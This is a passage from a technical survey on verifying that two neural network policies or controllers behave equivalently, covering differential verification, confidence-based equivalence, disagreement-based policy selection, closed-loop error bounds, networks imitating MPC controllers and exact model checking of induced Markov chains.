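Differential verification makes epsilon-equivalence much easier to prove, but it doesn't help with same-action equivalence. Let g₁ and g₂ be the score for "left" minus the score for "right" in each of two policies, and suppose a tool has proved that g₁ and g₂ differ by at most 0.2. Showing that the second policy turns left whenever the first one does means proving that g₂ ≥ 0 whenever g₁ ≥ 0. But the bound only implies that g₂ ≥ −0.2, and tightening it to 0.01 would still only imply that g₂ ≥ −0.01. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limits every form of differential verification, including those that don't use zonotopes.

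In experiments, VeryDiff proved slightly more cases of same-action equivalence without the difference zonotope than with it. On handwritten-digit networks that had been pruned and retrained, it proved 1,433 cases without the difference zonotope and 1,401 with it. On networks that had only been pruned, it proved 895 without it and 885 with it. Computing the difference takes time that the tool could otherwise spend splitting the input region.

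If the tool could assume g₁ ≥ 0.3, the original bound of 0.2 would be enough, because together they imply g₂ ≥ 0.1.

### Agreement where the reference is confident

Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a property that requires agreement only where the reference network has a clear lead. They measure the lead with softmax, a function that turns scores z₁, …, zₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

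softmaxᵢ(z) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

For a classifier, people usually read the result as the network's confidence in class i. Given a threshold δ of at least 0.5, f₂ is δ-Top-1 equivalent to f₁ if both choose the same class on every input where f₁'s confidence is at least δ.

Linear programs can't contain exponentials, so VeryDiff converts the confidence into a lead. If choice i has a confidence of at least δ, then (1 − δ) · exp(zᵢ) is at least δ times the sum of the other exponentials. It is therefore also at least δ · exp(zⱼ) for any single rival j. Taking logarithms gives

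zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.9, the lead is at least ln 9, or about 2.20. By the margin rule, the choice stays the same if no score changes by more than 1.0, because the lead then shrinks by at most 2.0.

| Confidence of the reference | Lead of at least | Change in each score needed to alter the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | any |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | about 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | about 2.30 |
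| 0.999 | 6.91 | about 3.45 |
| 0.9999999 | 16.12 | about 8.06 |

VeryDiff uses the same linear programs as before, but now requires f₁ to score k at least this far above every other choice. The conversion is exact for two choices, but for more it also includes some inputs with lower confidence. With five choices, for example, a score 2.20 above each of the other four gives a confidence of only 9/13, or about 0.69. Proofs remain valid because they cover more inputs than necessary, but the tool may find a disagreement that the property permits.

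The property is one-sided because it allows any disagreement where the reference network has low confidence, even if the new network has very high confidence there. Teuber and colleagues accept this because they treat the reference as the trusted network.

### Results for classifiers

The main test used small networks that sort particle jets from CERN's Large Hadron Collider into five types. Teuber and colleagues pruned 10% to 50% of the neurons, retrained the networks briefly and compared them with the originals. They used eight confidence thresholds and five sizes of input region, for 1,600 problems in total, each with a ten-minute limit.

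Of these, 1,427 had counterexamples. Pruning cut some networks' accuracy from about 75% to 35%, so many of the disagreements are unsurprising. Of the other 173 problems, VeryDiff proved 77 and the general verifier α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the problems that both proved, VeryDiff was about 325 times faster at the median.

VeryDiff's proofs also tended to cover more inputs. α,β-CROWN proved agreement for only ten of the pruned networks, and for seven of those, VeryDiff proved it at a lower confidence threshold. For the other three, both tools succeeded only at a threshold of 0.9999999, where the reference has to lead by more than 16, so these proofs guarantee very little.

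The difference zonotope helps with this property, as expected from the argument about leads. VeryDiff proved seven problems only when it used the difference zonotope, at thresholds from 0.9 to 0.9999, and three only when it didn't, all at 0.9999999. For one problem at 0.9, the proof took 300 seconds with the difference zonotope, but without it VeryDiff had covered 19% of the input region after ten minutes.

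All of these networks are classifiers, and so are the digit networks used to test plain same-action equivalence. The mathematics applies to any network that picks the highest score, but a policy's scores may not mean the same thing as a classifier's.

### What confidence means for a policy

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* explains that a policy network's outputs may be probabilities of taking each action or estimates of how desirable each action is, depending on the training method. If they are probabilities, an output of 0.9 means that the policy takes that action 90% of the time in that state, not that the action has a 90% chance of being right. Researchers can check a classifier's confidence against the true labels, but a state usually has no label for the correct action.

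If the deployed agent always takes the most probable action, δ-Top-1 equivalence guarantees that the two policies choose the same action wherever the reference is confident. The guarantee is much weaker if the agent samples its actions, because the property would still hold if the reference turned left with probability 0.9 and the new policy did so with probability 0.51.

A Q-network's score for an action estimates the total future reward after taking it, so softmax confidence depends on the scale of the rewards. If there are two actions and their scores differ by 0.3, the confidence in the higher-scoring one is 0.57. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change which policy is best, but it raises the difference to 3 and the confidence to 0.95.

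The ACAS Xu scores span a range of only 1, so no score can lead another by the 2.20 that a confidence of 0.9 requires. Any two ACAS Xu networks would therefore be 0.9-Top-1 equivalent, even if they never gave the same advice.

For a Q-network, it makes more sense to set the required lead t in units of reward, which the linear programs allow. Both policies must then choose the same action wherever every alternative would earn at least t less reward by the reference's estimate. By that estimate, the remaining disagreements lose little reward, but the estimate may be wrong, and many small losses can add up over a run.

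### Measuring the largest disagreement

A verifier can search for the largest disagreement between two policies instead of checking whether it stays within a fixed limit. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) choose between trained policies this way. They call the largest distance between two networks' outputs the pairwise disagreement threshold, or α.

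A verifier finds α by running a binary search on the joined networks. Suppose the distance can't exceed 16. The verifier first checks whether any input produces a distance of 8 or more. If so, it tests 12 next, and if not, it tests 4. Each test halves the remaining range, so four tests are enough to find α to within 1.

A policy's disagreement score is the average of its thresholds with all the other policies in the group. For example, if the threshold is 1 for policies P and Q, 9 for P and R, and 8 for Q and R, the scores are 5 for P, 4.5 for Q and 8.5 for R. R has the highest score, so the method removes it first. The method recalculates the scores after each round of removals and stops once the remaining scores are nearly equal.

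Each of Amir and colleagues' policies outputs a single number rather than choosing from a list of actions. The number might be how hard to push a cart, with the sign giving the direction. For two of the three tasks, they wanted a distance that reflects direction, since pushing the wrong way can end a run. But their formula leaves out the inputs on which one policy pushes left and the other pushes right. It finds the largest difference between the outputs when both are positive or zero, and the largest when both are negative or zero, then uses the smaller of the two.

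A similar search could work for policies that choose actions from a list. The verifier would look for the smallest lead above which the two policies always choose the same action, so a smaller lead would mean closer agreement.

### Choosing between trained policies

Amir and colleagues tested the method on three reinforcement learning tasks. For each task, they selected 16 policies that all did well under the training conditions and differed only in the random seed used in training. They defined a wider range of inputs, ran the selection on it, and separately measured how well each policy performed in new conditions from that range.

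- In Cartpole, the pole-balancing task, the cart's position ranged from −2.4 to 2.4 during training. In the new conditions, it could be as far out as 10 in either direction.
- In Mountain Car, the valley task, the new conditions moved the goal further away and started the car rolling in the wrong direction.
- Aurora, the Internet congestion controller, started sending data at 0.3 to 1.5 times the capacity of the connection in training, and at up to 8 times in the new conditions.

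The last column of the table, calculated here for comparison, gives the chance that a random selection of the same size would contain only good policies.

| Task | Good policies among the 16 | Policies selected | Good policies among those selected | Chance of this at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.8% |
| Mountain Car | 12 | 5 | 5 | 18% |
| Aurora | 7 | 3 | 3 | 6.3% |

The method removed every poor policy in all three tasks. Mountain Car is weak evidence because most of its policies were already good. The Cartpole and Aurora results are more convincing. In Aurora, the first four policies the method removed were the four worst. A second group of Aurora policies, trained for longer, gave similar results.

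The method also discarded many good policies, including seven of the 12 in Mountain Car. In the longer version of the paper, Amir and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a single good solution, so it can't keep policies that solve the same problem in different ways.

The networks were small, with two hidden layers of at most 64 neurons, but the searches still took a lot of computation. The Aurora experiments required 24,000 calls to the verifier Marabou, and all but 12 finished within 12 hours.

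Amir and colleagues also tried to find the largest disagreement with less computation. One method was a gradient attack, which repeatedly adjusts an input to push the two outputs apart. In Cartpole, it matched the verifier's result for only 56 of the 120 pairs, and the final selection included at least one poor policy under each of the three removal rules they tried. Testing 1,000 random inputs worked better in Cartpole, selecting the same three policies as the verifier under the rule that removes a quarter of the policies at a time. In Mountain Car and the first Aurora group, however, random inputs sometimes led to the selection of poor policies. Verification was the most reliable method, but the others were sometimes good enough.

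### When the whole group is wrong

Policies can also agree because they share a fault. Suppose ten of 16 policies output −1 in some state and steer into a wall, while the other six output 1 and avoid it. If all 16 agree everywhere else, the ten faulty policies each have a disagreement score of 0.8 and the six good ones each have a score of 1.33, so the method would remove the good policies first.

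This is unlikely if, as Amir and colleagues assume, poor policies fail in different ways. Their results partly support the assumption. Most of the policies were poor in both Cartpole (11 of 16) and Aurora (9 of 16), so the method would probably have failed if the poor ones had all made the same mistakes. Among the policies that the method removed, pairs of good ones also had lower average thresholds than pairs of poor ones (4 versus 8.44 in Cartpole, and 20.67 versus 26.22 in the first Aurora group).

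But these policies differed only in their random seeds. If the reward encourages something dangerous, or if training leaves out an important situation, they may all learn the same fault.

A whole group of policies can share a fault, as happened with policies for a small wheeled robot. The robot has seven distance sensors and can move forward, turn left or turn right. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* describes 780 policies for it, 260 from each of three training methods, all with success rates of at least 96% in training. The researchers checked each policy against six requirements. Three forbade moving forward into an obstacle when another direction was free, and the other three forbade turning on the spot forever.

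Only two of the 780 policies met all six requirements. One of the faults was endlessly alternating between left and right turns, and all 260 policies trained with DDQN would do this in at least one situation. Comparing those 260 policies with each other therefore could not have found one without the fault. The situation might differ from policy to policy, so the policies don't necessarily agree on any one input.

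Checking against requirements also took a lot of computation. Many of the full-circle checks, which follow the robot through 12 decisions in a row, reached the 12-hour limit. Gradient attacks were faster but found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision faults that the verifier found. The researchers reproduced some of the collisions and loops on a real robot.

Both remaining policies were trained with a method called PPO. To choose between them, the researchers used binary search to find the smallest distance to an obstacle straight ahead at which each policy would still move forward. One policy needed twice as much space as the other. Both had passed the collision checks, so the researchers preferred the one that needed less space, because it tends to take shorter routes.

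## From a small difference in action to a difference in outcome

Epsilon-equivalence bounds the difference between two policies' actions only when both see the same state. In a closed loop, their states can differ after the first step, so their next actions can differ because of both the policies and their inputs. Marzari and colleagues point out that a single policy can similarly be robust to small errors at every step and still cause an accident later, because the errors compound.

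### How the gap grows

Suppose that the environment is deterministic, and that F(x, u) is the next state after action u in state x. Let π₁ be the reference policy, π₂ the new one, and x and y the states they have reached. Subtracting and adding F(y, π₁(y)), the state that the reference policy would reach from y, splits the difference between the next states into two parts:

F(x, π₁(x)) − F(y, π₂(y)) = [F(x, π₁(x)) − F(y, π₁(y))] + [F(y, π₁(y)) − F(y, π₂(y))].

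The first bracket contains one policy and two states. Let L be the largest factor by which one step under the reference policy can multiply the distance between two states. The second bracket contains one state and two actions, which differ by at most ε. If a change in the action changes the next state by at most Lu times as much, then

new gap ≤ L · old gap + Lu · ε.

The gap starts at 0, so after T steps it is at most

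Lu · ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)).

The table shows this bound for Lu = 0.1 and ε = 0.05.

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.05 | 0.080 |
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.25 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.5 | 689 |

Both extremes can occur in the same environment. Suppose the next state is 1.1x + 0.1u. If the reference policy always outputs 0, then L = 1.1, and the states under a new policy that always outputs 0.05 drift away from the reference states exactly as fast as the bound allows. If the reference policy outputs −2x, the next state is 0.9x, so L = 0.9. The states under a new policy that outputs −2x + 0.05 then never get more than 0.05 away from the reference states, because both policies steer back towards 0.

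L therefore has to describe the policy and the environment together. In the second case, the environment alone multiplies a gap by 1.1, and the policy's reaction can change that by up to 0.1 · 2 = 0.2 times the gap. Adding the two gives L = 1.3 and a bound of about 8,300 after 50 steps, because the sum does not account for the reaction working against the drift.

The bound on the actions must hold in every state the new policy reaches, including states the reference policy never visits. The reference policy's action must also change gradually with the state. A policy that picks from a list, like ACAS Xu, can give different advice in two almost identical states, so L may not be finite. Even a gap of 0.05 is harmless only if the reference policy stays more than 0.05 away from every obstacle.

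Small differences are a particular problem in chaotic systems, where nearby trajectories separate exponentially until they are as far apart as the system allows. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) compresses a network that predicts the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, from 4.2 million parameters to 67,000 and tries to prove that the two networks stay epsilon-close. Even if they are close on every single prediction, they may not stay close over a long run.

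### Policies that choose at random

If the policies or the environment are random, a coupling can link the two runs. Suppose that in every state, some coupling makes the two policies choose different actions with probability at most d. When the actions are discrete, the smallest possible probability of disagreement in a state is half the sum, over all actions, of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities. For example, if one policy turns left with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.51, and both otherwise turn right, the smallest probability of disagreement is 0.39.

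Now let both runs start in the same state and use the same random draws for the environment. They stay in the same state for as long as they choose the same actions, which they do for T steps with probability at least (1 − d)^T. One run can fail without the other only after they have separated, so their failure probabilities over T steps differ by at most

1 − (1 − d)^T.

For d = 0.001 and T = 200, the bound is about 0.18. No tighter bound is possible without further information, because the difference equals the bound when the old policy never fails and the new one takes a fatal action with probability 0.001 at every step. The bound is therefore of little use for rare failures. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.001 over 200 steps would require d to be about 0.000005.

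The coupling bound also depends only on whether two actions differ, not on how much. Many policies with continuous actions add normally distributed noise to a network's output. If the two networks' outputs differ by 0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best coupling still gives different actions about 4% of the time. Over 50 steps, the bound reaches 0.87, even if the environment would quickly correct such small differences.

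For two deterministic policies, d is 1 if they disagree in any state. A better bound is the probability that the reference policy reaches a state where they disagree within T steps, because the runs can't differ before then. Policies A and B from the first example disagree only at M, which A never reaches from S, so this bound is 0.

### What a different action costs

The coupling bound treats every disagreement as if it could be fatal. The performance difference identity instead weighs each action by its effect on the expected reward. It uses the advantage A_old(s, a), which is the change in expected total reward if the agent takes action a once in state s and otherwise follows the old policy. Over a fixed number of steps,

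J(new) − J(old) = E_new[A_old(s₁, a₁) + A_old(s₂, a₂) + …],

where J is the expected total reward and E_new is the average over runs of the new policy. If the policy's objective discounts later rewards, the same discount applies to later advantages.

Suppose one agent uses the new policy for the first step and the old one afterwards, a second agent uses the new policy for the first two steps, and so on. Each additional step under the new policy changes the expected total reward by the average advantage at that step, so the difference in expected total reward between the two policies is the sum of these advantages.

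In the earlier example, suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. Policy A then has an expected reward of 0.9 from either S or M. Policy D first takes "long" to M, where A's expected reward is still 0.9, so this action has an advantage of 0. It then takes "wait", which raises the expected reward from 0.9 to 0.95, an advantage of 0.05. The two advantages sum to 0.05, which equals the difference between D's and A's probabilities of reaching the goal. Policy B would also gain 0.05 by waiting at M, but it never reaches M, so the identity correctly gives a difference of 0.

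The identity can also give a tighter bound than the coupling argument. Suppose again that d = 0.001 and T = 200, and that a run earns a reward of 1 if it avoids failure and 0 otherwise. If no single choice of action can change the old policy's chance of success by more than 0.05, the two failure probabilities differ by at most 200 · 0.001 · 0.05 = 0.01, compared with 0.18 from the coupling bound.

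The difficulty is finding the advantages. A Q-network provides estimates, but a proof needs bounds on the true values.

### Networks that replace a model predictive controller

Comparisons of whole runs are most advanced for networks that imitate model predictive control (MPC). At each step, an MPC controller uses a model of the system to plan several steps ahead. It looks for the plan that minimizes a cost function within the limits on states and actions, carries out the first action and then plans again. If the model is linear and the cost function quadratic, the resulting policy consists of linear pieces, which a computer can calculate in advance, although there may be too many for this to be practical. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, counted 2,235 pieces for one small system of masses and springs, and 9,161 after adding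 another control input. For four other systems, they stopped the calculation after an hour.

A network that imitates the controller needs much less memory and time. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) describes a power converter whose cheap microcontroller has 100 microseconds for each decision, and the network takes at most 27.5 microseconds.

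These networks learn from examples of the MPC controller's actions, not through reinforcement learning. The same checks would work on a reinforcement learning policy, but a policy that takes better actions than the controller would have a large error.

### Computing the worst-case gap exactly

Both papers compute the largest difference between the network and the MPC controller with mixed-integer linear programming. Take a ReLU neuron with input a and output z, where a lies between a negative number m and a positive number M. Four linear constraints and a variable β, which must be 0 or 1, describe it exactly:

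z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ M · β, z ≤ a − m · (1 − β).

If β = 1, the second and fourth constraints force z to equal a, so the neuron is on. If β = 0, the first and third force z to equal 0, so the neuron is off.

The program encodes the MPC controller through the optimality conditions that its best plan must satisfy. For each limit, another variable with the value 0 or 1 indicates whether the plan reaches the limit or the limit has no influence on the plan. The full program gives both controllers the same state and maximises the difference between their actions. This is the same construction as Xiang and Shao's merged network, with an optimisation problem in place of one of the networks.

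The solver also returns the state with the largest error, which Fabiani and Goulart suggest adding to the training data. Solving the program takes exponentially longer as the network gets wider or deeper. Longer plans also increase the solving time because they add constraints.

### Treating the gap as a disturbance

Let the next state be Ax + Bu, and let e(x) be the network's action minus the MPC controller's action. Under the network, the next state is then

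Ax + B · u_NN(x) = Ax + B · u_MPC(x) + B · e(x).

The network's closed loop is therefore the MPC closed loop with a disturbance e(x) added at every step. As in the work of Alsmeier and colleagues, the network is safe if e(x) never exceeds the largest disturbance the MPC controller can withstand. This guarantee holds for runs of any length because the proof for the original controller already covers disturbances at every step.

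Schwan and colleagues applied this argument to a tube MPC controller for the power converter. Tube MPC plans with stricter limits than the real ones, which leaves room for the state to stray from the plan. They designed the controller to tolerate errors of up to 0.1 in its commands, which range from 0 to 1. Their network had a worst-case error of 0.073, so it respects the real limits from every state in which the tube controller works. It also brings the system from any of those states to a small region around the target, where a linear controller can take over and bring it to the target.

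Engineers usually need this tolerance for real disturbances, such as distortion from the converter's switching. The network takes up 0.073 of it, leaving only 0.027 for everything else.

Fabiani and Goulart start from an ordinary MPC controller, which has no planned tolerance but can still withstand small pushes. They give two conditions:

- The worst-case error is below a threshold ζ. The state then stays within its limits and converges to a region around the target.
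- Near the target, the error changes by less than ϑ times the change in the state. If the region from the first condition is small enough, the state then converges to the target itself.

The second condition is necessary because a bound such as 0.01 would allow the two controllers' actions to differ by 0.01 even at the target, which could keep the system from settling there. If the controllers agree at the target and the difference grows slowly with distance, it shrinks as the state approaches the target. They must agree at the target because a constant difference also meets the slow-growth requirement, but it moves the point where the system comes to rest.

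The tests used six arrangements of two to four masses, connected by damped springs to each other and to walls. "Slope" in the table is the largest rate at which the error changes near the target.

| Arrangement | Worst-case error | Threshold ζ | Slope of the error | Threshold ϑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.002 | 1.52 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| b | 0.007 | 1.78 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| c | 0.283 | 1 | 1.49 | 0.14 |
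| d | 0.009 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| e | 0.007 | 0.71 | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| f | 0.031 | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

All six networks met the first condition, and all but c and f met the second. Computing the worst-case error took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes. In simulations from 1,000 starting states per arrangement, the networks' average cost was at most about 0.01% higher than the MPC controller's. This was true even of c and f, so a network can perform well without meeting the second condition.

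These systems are easy to control because damped springs bring the masses to rest on their own. Commands range from −1 to 1, so in arrangements a and b even a network that always outputs 0 would meet the first condition. Fabiani and Goulart estimated some of the quantities that determine ζ numerically, so the thresholds are less certain than the exactly computed errors.

### Checking stability directly

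Schwan and colleagues also trained a network to imitate an ordinary MPC controller for the power converter. The network's worst-case error was 0.24, almost a quarter of the range of possible commands. The MPC controller was not designed to tolerate a specified amount of error, so they had no threshold to compare this with and checked the network's stability directly.

The check uses J*(x), the cost of the best MPC plan from state x. If every action of the network leads to a state with a sufficiently lower J*, the system keeps getting closer to the target, even when the network's actions differ from the MPC controller's. The solver searched for a state from which the network's action doesn't lower J* enough and found none, which proves that the network is stable in some region around the target.

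That region is smaller than the one in which the MPC controller works. Schwan and colleagues enclosed it in a polygon, and even this polygon excludes some of the states in which the MPC controller works. They also computed a part of the region in which stability is certain, but this part is very small because they used a loose bound on how fast the network's output can change. The largest error occurs at zero current and 6.79 volts, close to the upper limit of 7 volts.

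The direct check can prove convergence even when a network doesn't meet the two thresholds. Schwan and colleagues compared the methods on a simple system with a position and a velocity, which doesn't return to its target by itself. To prove convergence to the target, Fabiani and Goulart's method required a worst-case error below 0.001 and a slope below 0.0436. None of the networks met the error requirement, and their slopes were generally orders of magnitude too large. The direct check proved convergence for most of them, including some very small ones.

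On larger networks, the solver finished the direct check sooner than it calculated the worst-case error, even though the direct check involves a harder type of optimisation problem.

### Faster and more general bounds

Mixed-integer programming requires networks made of linear pieces, such as ReLU networks. Drummond, Duncan and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks*, use semidefinite programming instead, which also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh. They replace each neuron with quadratic inequalities that its input and output always satisfy. The MPC plan has to satisfy inequalities too, for example that it costs no more than doing nothing. The solver then combines these inequalities to prove a bound of the form

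(u_NN(x) − u_MPC(x))² ≤ γₓ · ‖x‖² + γ.

The target is at 0, so the first term shrinks as the system approaches the target. If γ is 0, the error disappears at the target, as Fabiani and Goulart's second condition requires. The calculation doesn't have to check combinations of active and inactive neurons, but it gives an upper bound rather than the exact maximum. It also covers only controllers with a single output and no limits on the state. Drummond and colleagues also use the same inequalities to design an MPC controller that stays close to a given network.

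*Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) tries to speed up the exact method by tightening the bounds m and M in each neuron's constraints, which helps the solver rule out combinations sooner. Out of 100 networks with six layers of 10 neurons, the solver found the worst-case error for 67 within an hour using simple interval bounds, and for 73 using the tightest possible bounds. The gain is small because much of the difficulty lies in the MPC controller's constraints, which these bounds don't affect.

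Tighter bounds help more in finding which states a network can reach over several steps. Sosnin and Tsay treat each time step as additional layers, so four steps turn a six-layer network into a very deep one. The table shows their results for 100 networks, with one direction of the reachable set per network.

| Bounds on each neuron | Networks solved within an hour | Average time for the bounds | Average time for the solver |
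|---|---|---|---|
| Simple intervals | 76 | 0.03 seconds | 996 seconds |
| Linear programs | 96 | 85 seconds | 272 seconds |
| Exact | 100 | 1,126 seconds | 5.7 seconds |

The solver times are averages over the networks that every method solved. On those networks, the linear programs take the least time in total. But all the methods except the exact one produced state ranges that grew exponentially from step to step, while the true ranges shrank. An over-approximation can therefore make L appear to be above 1 when the real loop brings states closer together.

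### Following two loops at once

Another way to compare two policies is to compute which pairs of states they can reach together. Suppose the policies −2x and −2x + 0.05 again run in the environment with next state 1.1x + 0.1u, both starting from the same unknown state between 0 and 1. After ten steps, the first policy's state can be anywhere from 0 to 0.349 and the second's anywhere from 0.033 to 0.381. Taken separately, these ranges allow a gap of up to 0.381, but the gap is always 0.033 when both policies start from the same state.

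Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025), in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, come close to turning a small difference in action into a bound on the difference in outcome. The paper links two closed loops. The first uses a safety filter, which solves an optimisation problem to change a controller's command as little as possible while avoiding unsafe states. The second replaces the filter with a neural network. The paper computes a box containing every state the second loop can reach, then enlarges it by the largest possible gap between the two loops' states so that it also covers the first.

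To calculate the gap, they use a continuous-time version of the recursion:

rate of change of the gap ≤ c · gap + ℓ · M.

M is the network's largest error, ℓ is the most that a unit change in action can alter the state's rate of change, and c replaces L. If c is negative and constant, the gap never exceeds ℓ · M/|c|. If c is positive, the bound grows exponentially.

In one experiment, a point moves towards a target while avoiding a round obstacle. The filter prevents collisions, but it can leave the point stuck at the edge of the obstacle. Ajeyemi and colleagues computed the boxes for 12 sets of starting states in about two seconds and used them to tell which sets lead to the target and which lead to the point getting stuck.

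These results depend on a network error of 0.19, the largest found on a grid of 99,472 training points, but the error between grid points could be larger. The theorem as printed also takes c from the slope of straight lines that bound the network, although the network itself can be steeper. For inputs between −1 and 1, for example, ReLU(x) lies between two lines with slope 0.5, but its own slope is 1 for positive x. The real gap can therefore grow faster than the computed one. A proved error bound would fix the first problem, and basing c on the network's own steepness would fix the second.

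Other recent methods analyze a single control loop. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between bounding the network's command and calculating how the system can move until the next command. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines this kind of forward analysis with a backward search for the states from which a system can reach a given set.

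Such tools can analyze a pair of loops if the pair is combined into a single loop. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines its problem by a set of initial states, a network, the system's equations, a time horizon and the states to avoid. To compare two policies, one could use a state that contains both x and y, a merged network that runs both policies, and initial states with x = y. The states to avoid would be those where x and y are too far apart. This doubles the number of state variables, which can make the analysis much harder. The tool also has to keep track of the condition x = y, which a box around the initial states would lose.

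Differential verification could avoid some of this over-approximation. In a linear environment, the difference between the next states is A times the difference between the current states plus B times the difference between the actions. A tool could treat this step as another layer of the two networks, since the layer formula already allows the networks' inputs to differ. None of the closed-loop methods above does this.

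Other methods compare two networks only to simplify the analysis of a single control loop. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) bounds the difference between a controller and a smaller version of it, as Xiang and Shao did for ACAS Xu. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) presents a method that builds the smaller network during the proof. For a simulated quadrotor, the method could reuse one reduced network once the quadrotor began to settle at its target height, with hardly any loss of precision.

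The reverse problem is to keep the controller and change the system. *Data-Based Clustering and Control of Similar Biological Systems* (2026) bounds how far the trajectories of two similar systems can differ under the same controller. This bound is proportional to the size of the external input, and the bound on the difference in cost is proportional to the square of that size. The same problem arises when a policy trained in a simulator is used on a real machine.

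### What each method needs to know about the environment

| Method | Required knowledge |
|---|---|
| Largest difference between two networks' actions | The range of states to check |
| Recursion for the gap | L and Lu for all states that the two loops can reach |
| Coupling bound | The number of steps, and that both policies face the same environment |
| Performance difference identity | The old policy's advantages in the states that the new policy visits |
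| Fabiani and Goulart; Schwan and colleagues | A linear model and the limits on states and actions |
| Sosnin and Tsay, several steps | A linear model and the set of initial states |
| Ajeyemi and colleagues | The system's equations, with the action entering linearly and no outside disturbances |
| *Closing the Loop* | The system's equations, the possible disturbances, the time step and the horizon |

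An L estimated from sample runs is not enough for a proof, because an untested pair of states could separate faster. Drummond and colleagues note that model-free reinforcement learning, unlike MPC, doesn't need an accurate model of the system. Where no such model exists, the coupling bound still applies, but most other methods for comparing whole runs cannot be used.

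## Exact comparison in a finite model of the environment

If the environment is a known MDP with finitely many states, a computer can build the Markov chain that each policy induces and calculate its probabilities directly, without bounding how far two runs can diverge.

### Building the induced chain

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, present a tool that does this for trained networks. It connects a network to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. Such a program calculates, for example, the probability that a system ever reaches a given state. The user describes the environment in a modelling language called PRISM, and the tool builds the chain as follows:

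1. Put the start state on a list.
2. Take a state from the list, feed it to the policy and note the chosen action.
3. Look up which states this action can lead to, and add these transitions and their probabilities to the chain.
4. Put any new states on the list and go back to step 2. Stop when the list is empty.

For policy A of the four-policy example, the tool starts at S, where A chooses "short". This action leads to the goal or the crash, which are both final states, so the chain has three states and the tool never runs the policy at M. Policy B produces the same chain, while the chains of C and D also contain M.

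The tool needs only the network's output at each reachable state. It doesn't analyse the weights, so it can handle networks of any size, and the two policies can have completely different structures. The hardness results for comparing networks don't apply, because they concern regions of inputs and the tool checks a finite list of states.

### Comparing two chains

Both chains take their states from the same MDP, so a program does not need to search for a matching between those states. It can check, state by state, that both chains have the same transitions with the same probabilities. The first mismatch is a counterexample. For A and C, it occurs at S, where A goes to the goal or the crash and C goes to M. If the actions matter too, the program can store and compare the action chosen in each state.

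To compare risk instead, let p(s) be the probability of a crash from state s. Then p(crash) = 1, p(goal) = 0, and for every other state p(s) is the average of p over the next states, weighted by their probabilities. For D, this gives p(M) = 0.95 · 0 + 0.05 · 1 = 0.05 and p(S) = p(M) = 0.05. If a chain contains loops, the equations depend on one another. For example, if "wait" left the vehicle at M half of the time and otherwise had the same two outcomes in the same ratio, then p(M) = 0.5 · p(M) + 0.025, which again gives 0.05.

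Model checkers often approximate the solution because this is faster. To prove that D is no riskier than A, the upper bound for D must then be no higher than the lower bound for A, which is easy to achieve because their crash probabilities are 0.05 and 0.1. But A and C both crash with probability 0.1, so approximate bounds can't prove that C is no riskier than A, however tight they are. Ties like this require exact arithmetic, which Storm also supports.

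### How much smaller the chain is

Fixing a policy removes from the model every action the policy doesn't choose and every state reachable only through those actions. The table shows the savings in five of the environments that Gross and colleagues tested.

| Environment | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Transitions in the MDP | Transitions in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 17 | 14 | 152 | 34 |
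| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 130 | 89,506 | 377 |
| James Bond (Atari game) | 172,032 | 159,744 | 3,182,592 | 1,105,920 |
| Avoiding two obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 |

On the 10 × 10 grid, Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP but could check the chain. Building that chain took 52 minutes and checking it took less than four. On a 12 × 12 grid, Storm failed to check the chain too.

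The grid chain is so large because the policy controls only the agent. The agent and the two obstacles can each be in any of 100 cells, and the obstacles' random movements make all 100³ = 1,000,000 combinations reachable. A third obstacle would raise the number to as many as 100 million.

In the same experiments, Gross and colleagues compared two taxi policies. They calculated each policy's probability of running out of fuel and its probability of finishing two jobs, for various fuel tank sizes. They then changed the policies' observations, for example by reporting every fuel level from 6 to 10 as 6, and calculated the probabilities again.

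Another example is a taxi whose sensor can't tell fuel levels 8, 9 and 10 apart. The tool then allows every action that the policy would choose at any of these levels, which makes the policy permissive. Storm computes the best and worst case of this permissive policy. If one policy's worst case is better than another's best case, the first policy is better whichever of the allowed actions the taxi takes.

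### Networks that behave alike for different reasons

The Rashomon effect, a term from research on classifiers, occurs when several models make the same predictions but rely on different input features. Gross and colleagues looked for it in the 100 taxi networks described earlier. Storm had computed an optimal policy for finishing five jobs, and the training data listed that policy's action in every state of the MDP. The networks differed only in their random seeds.

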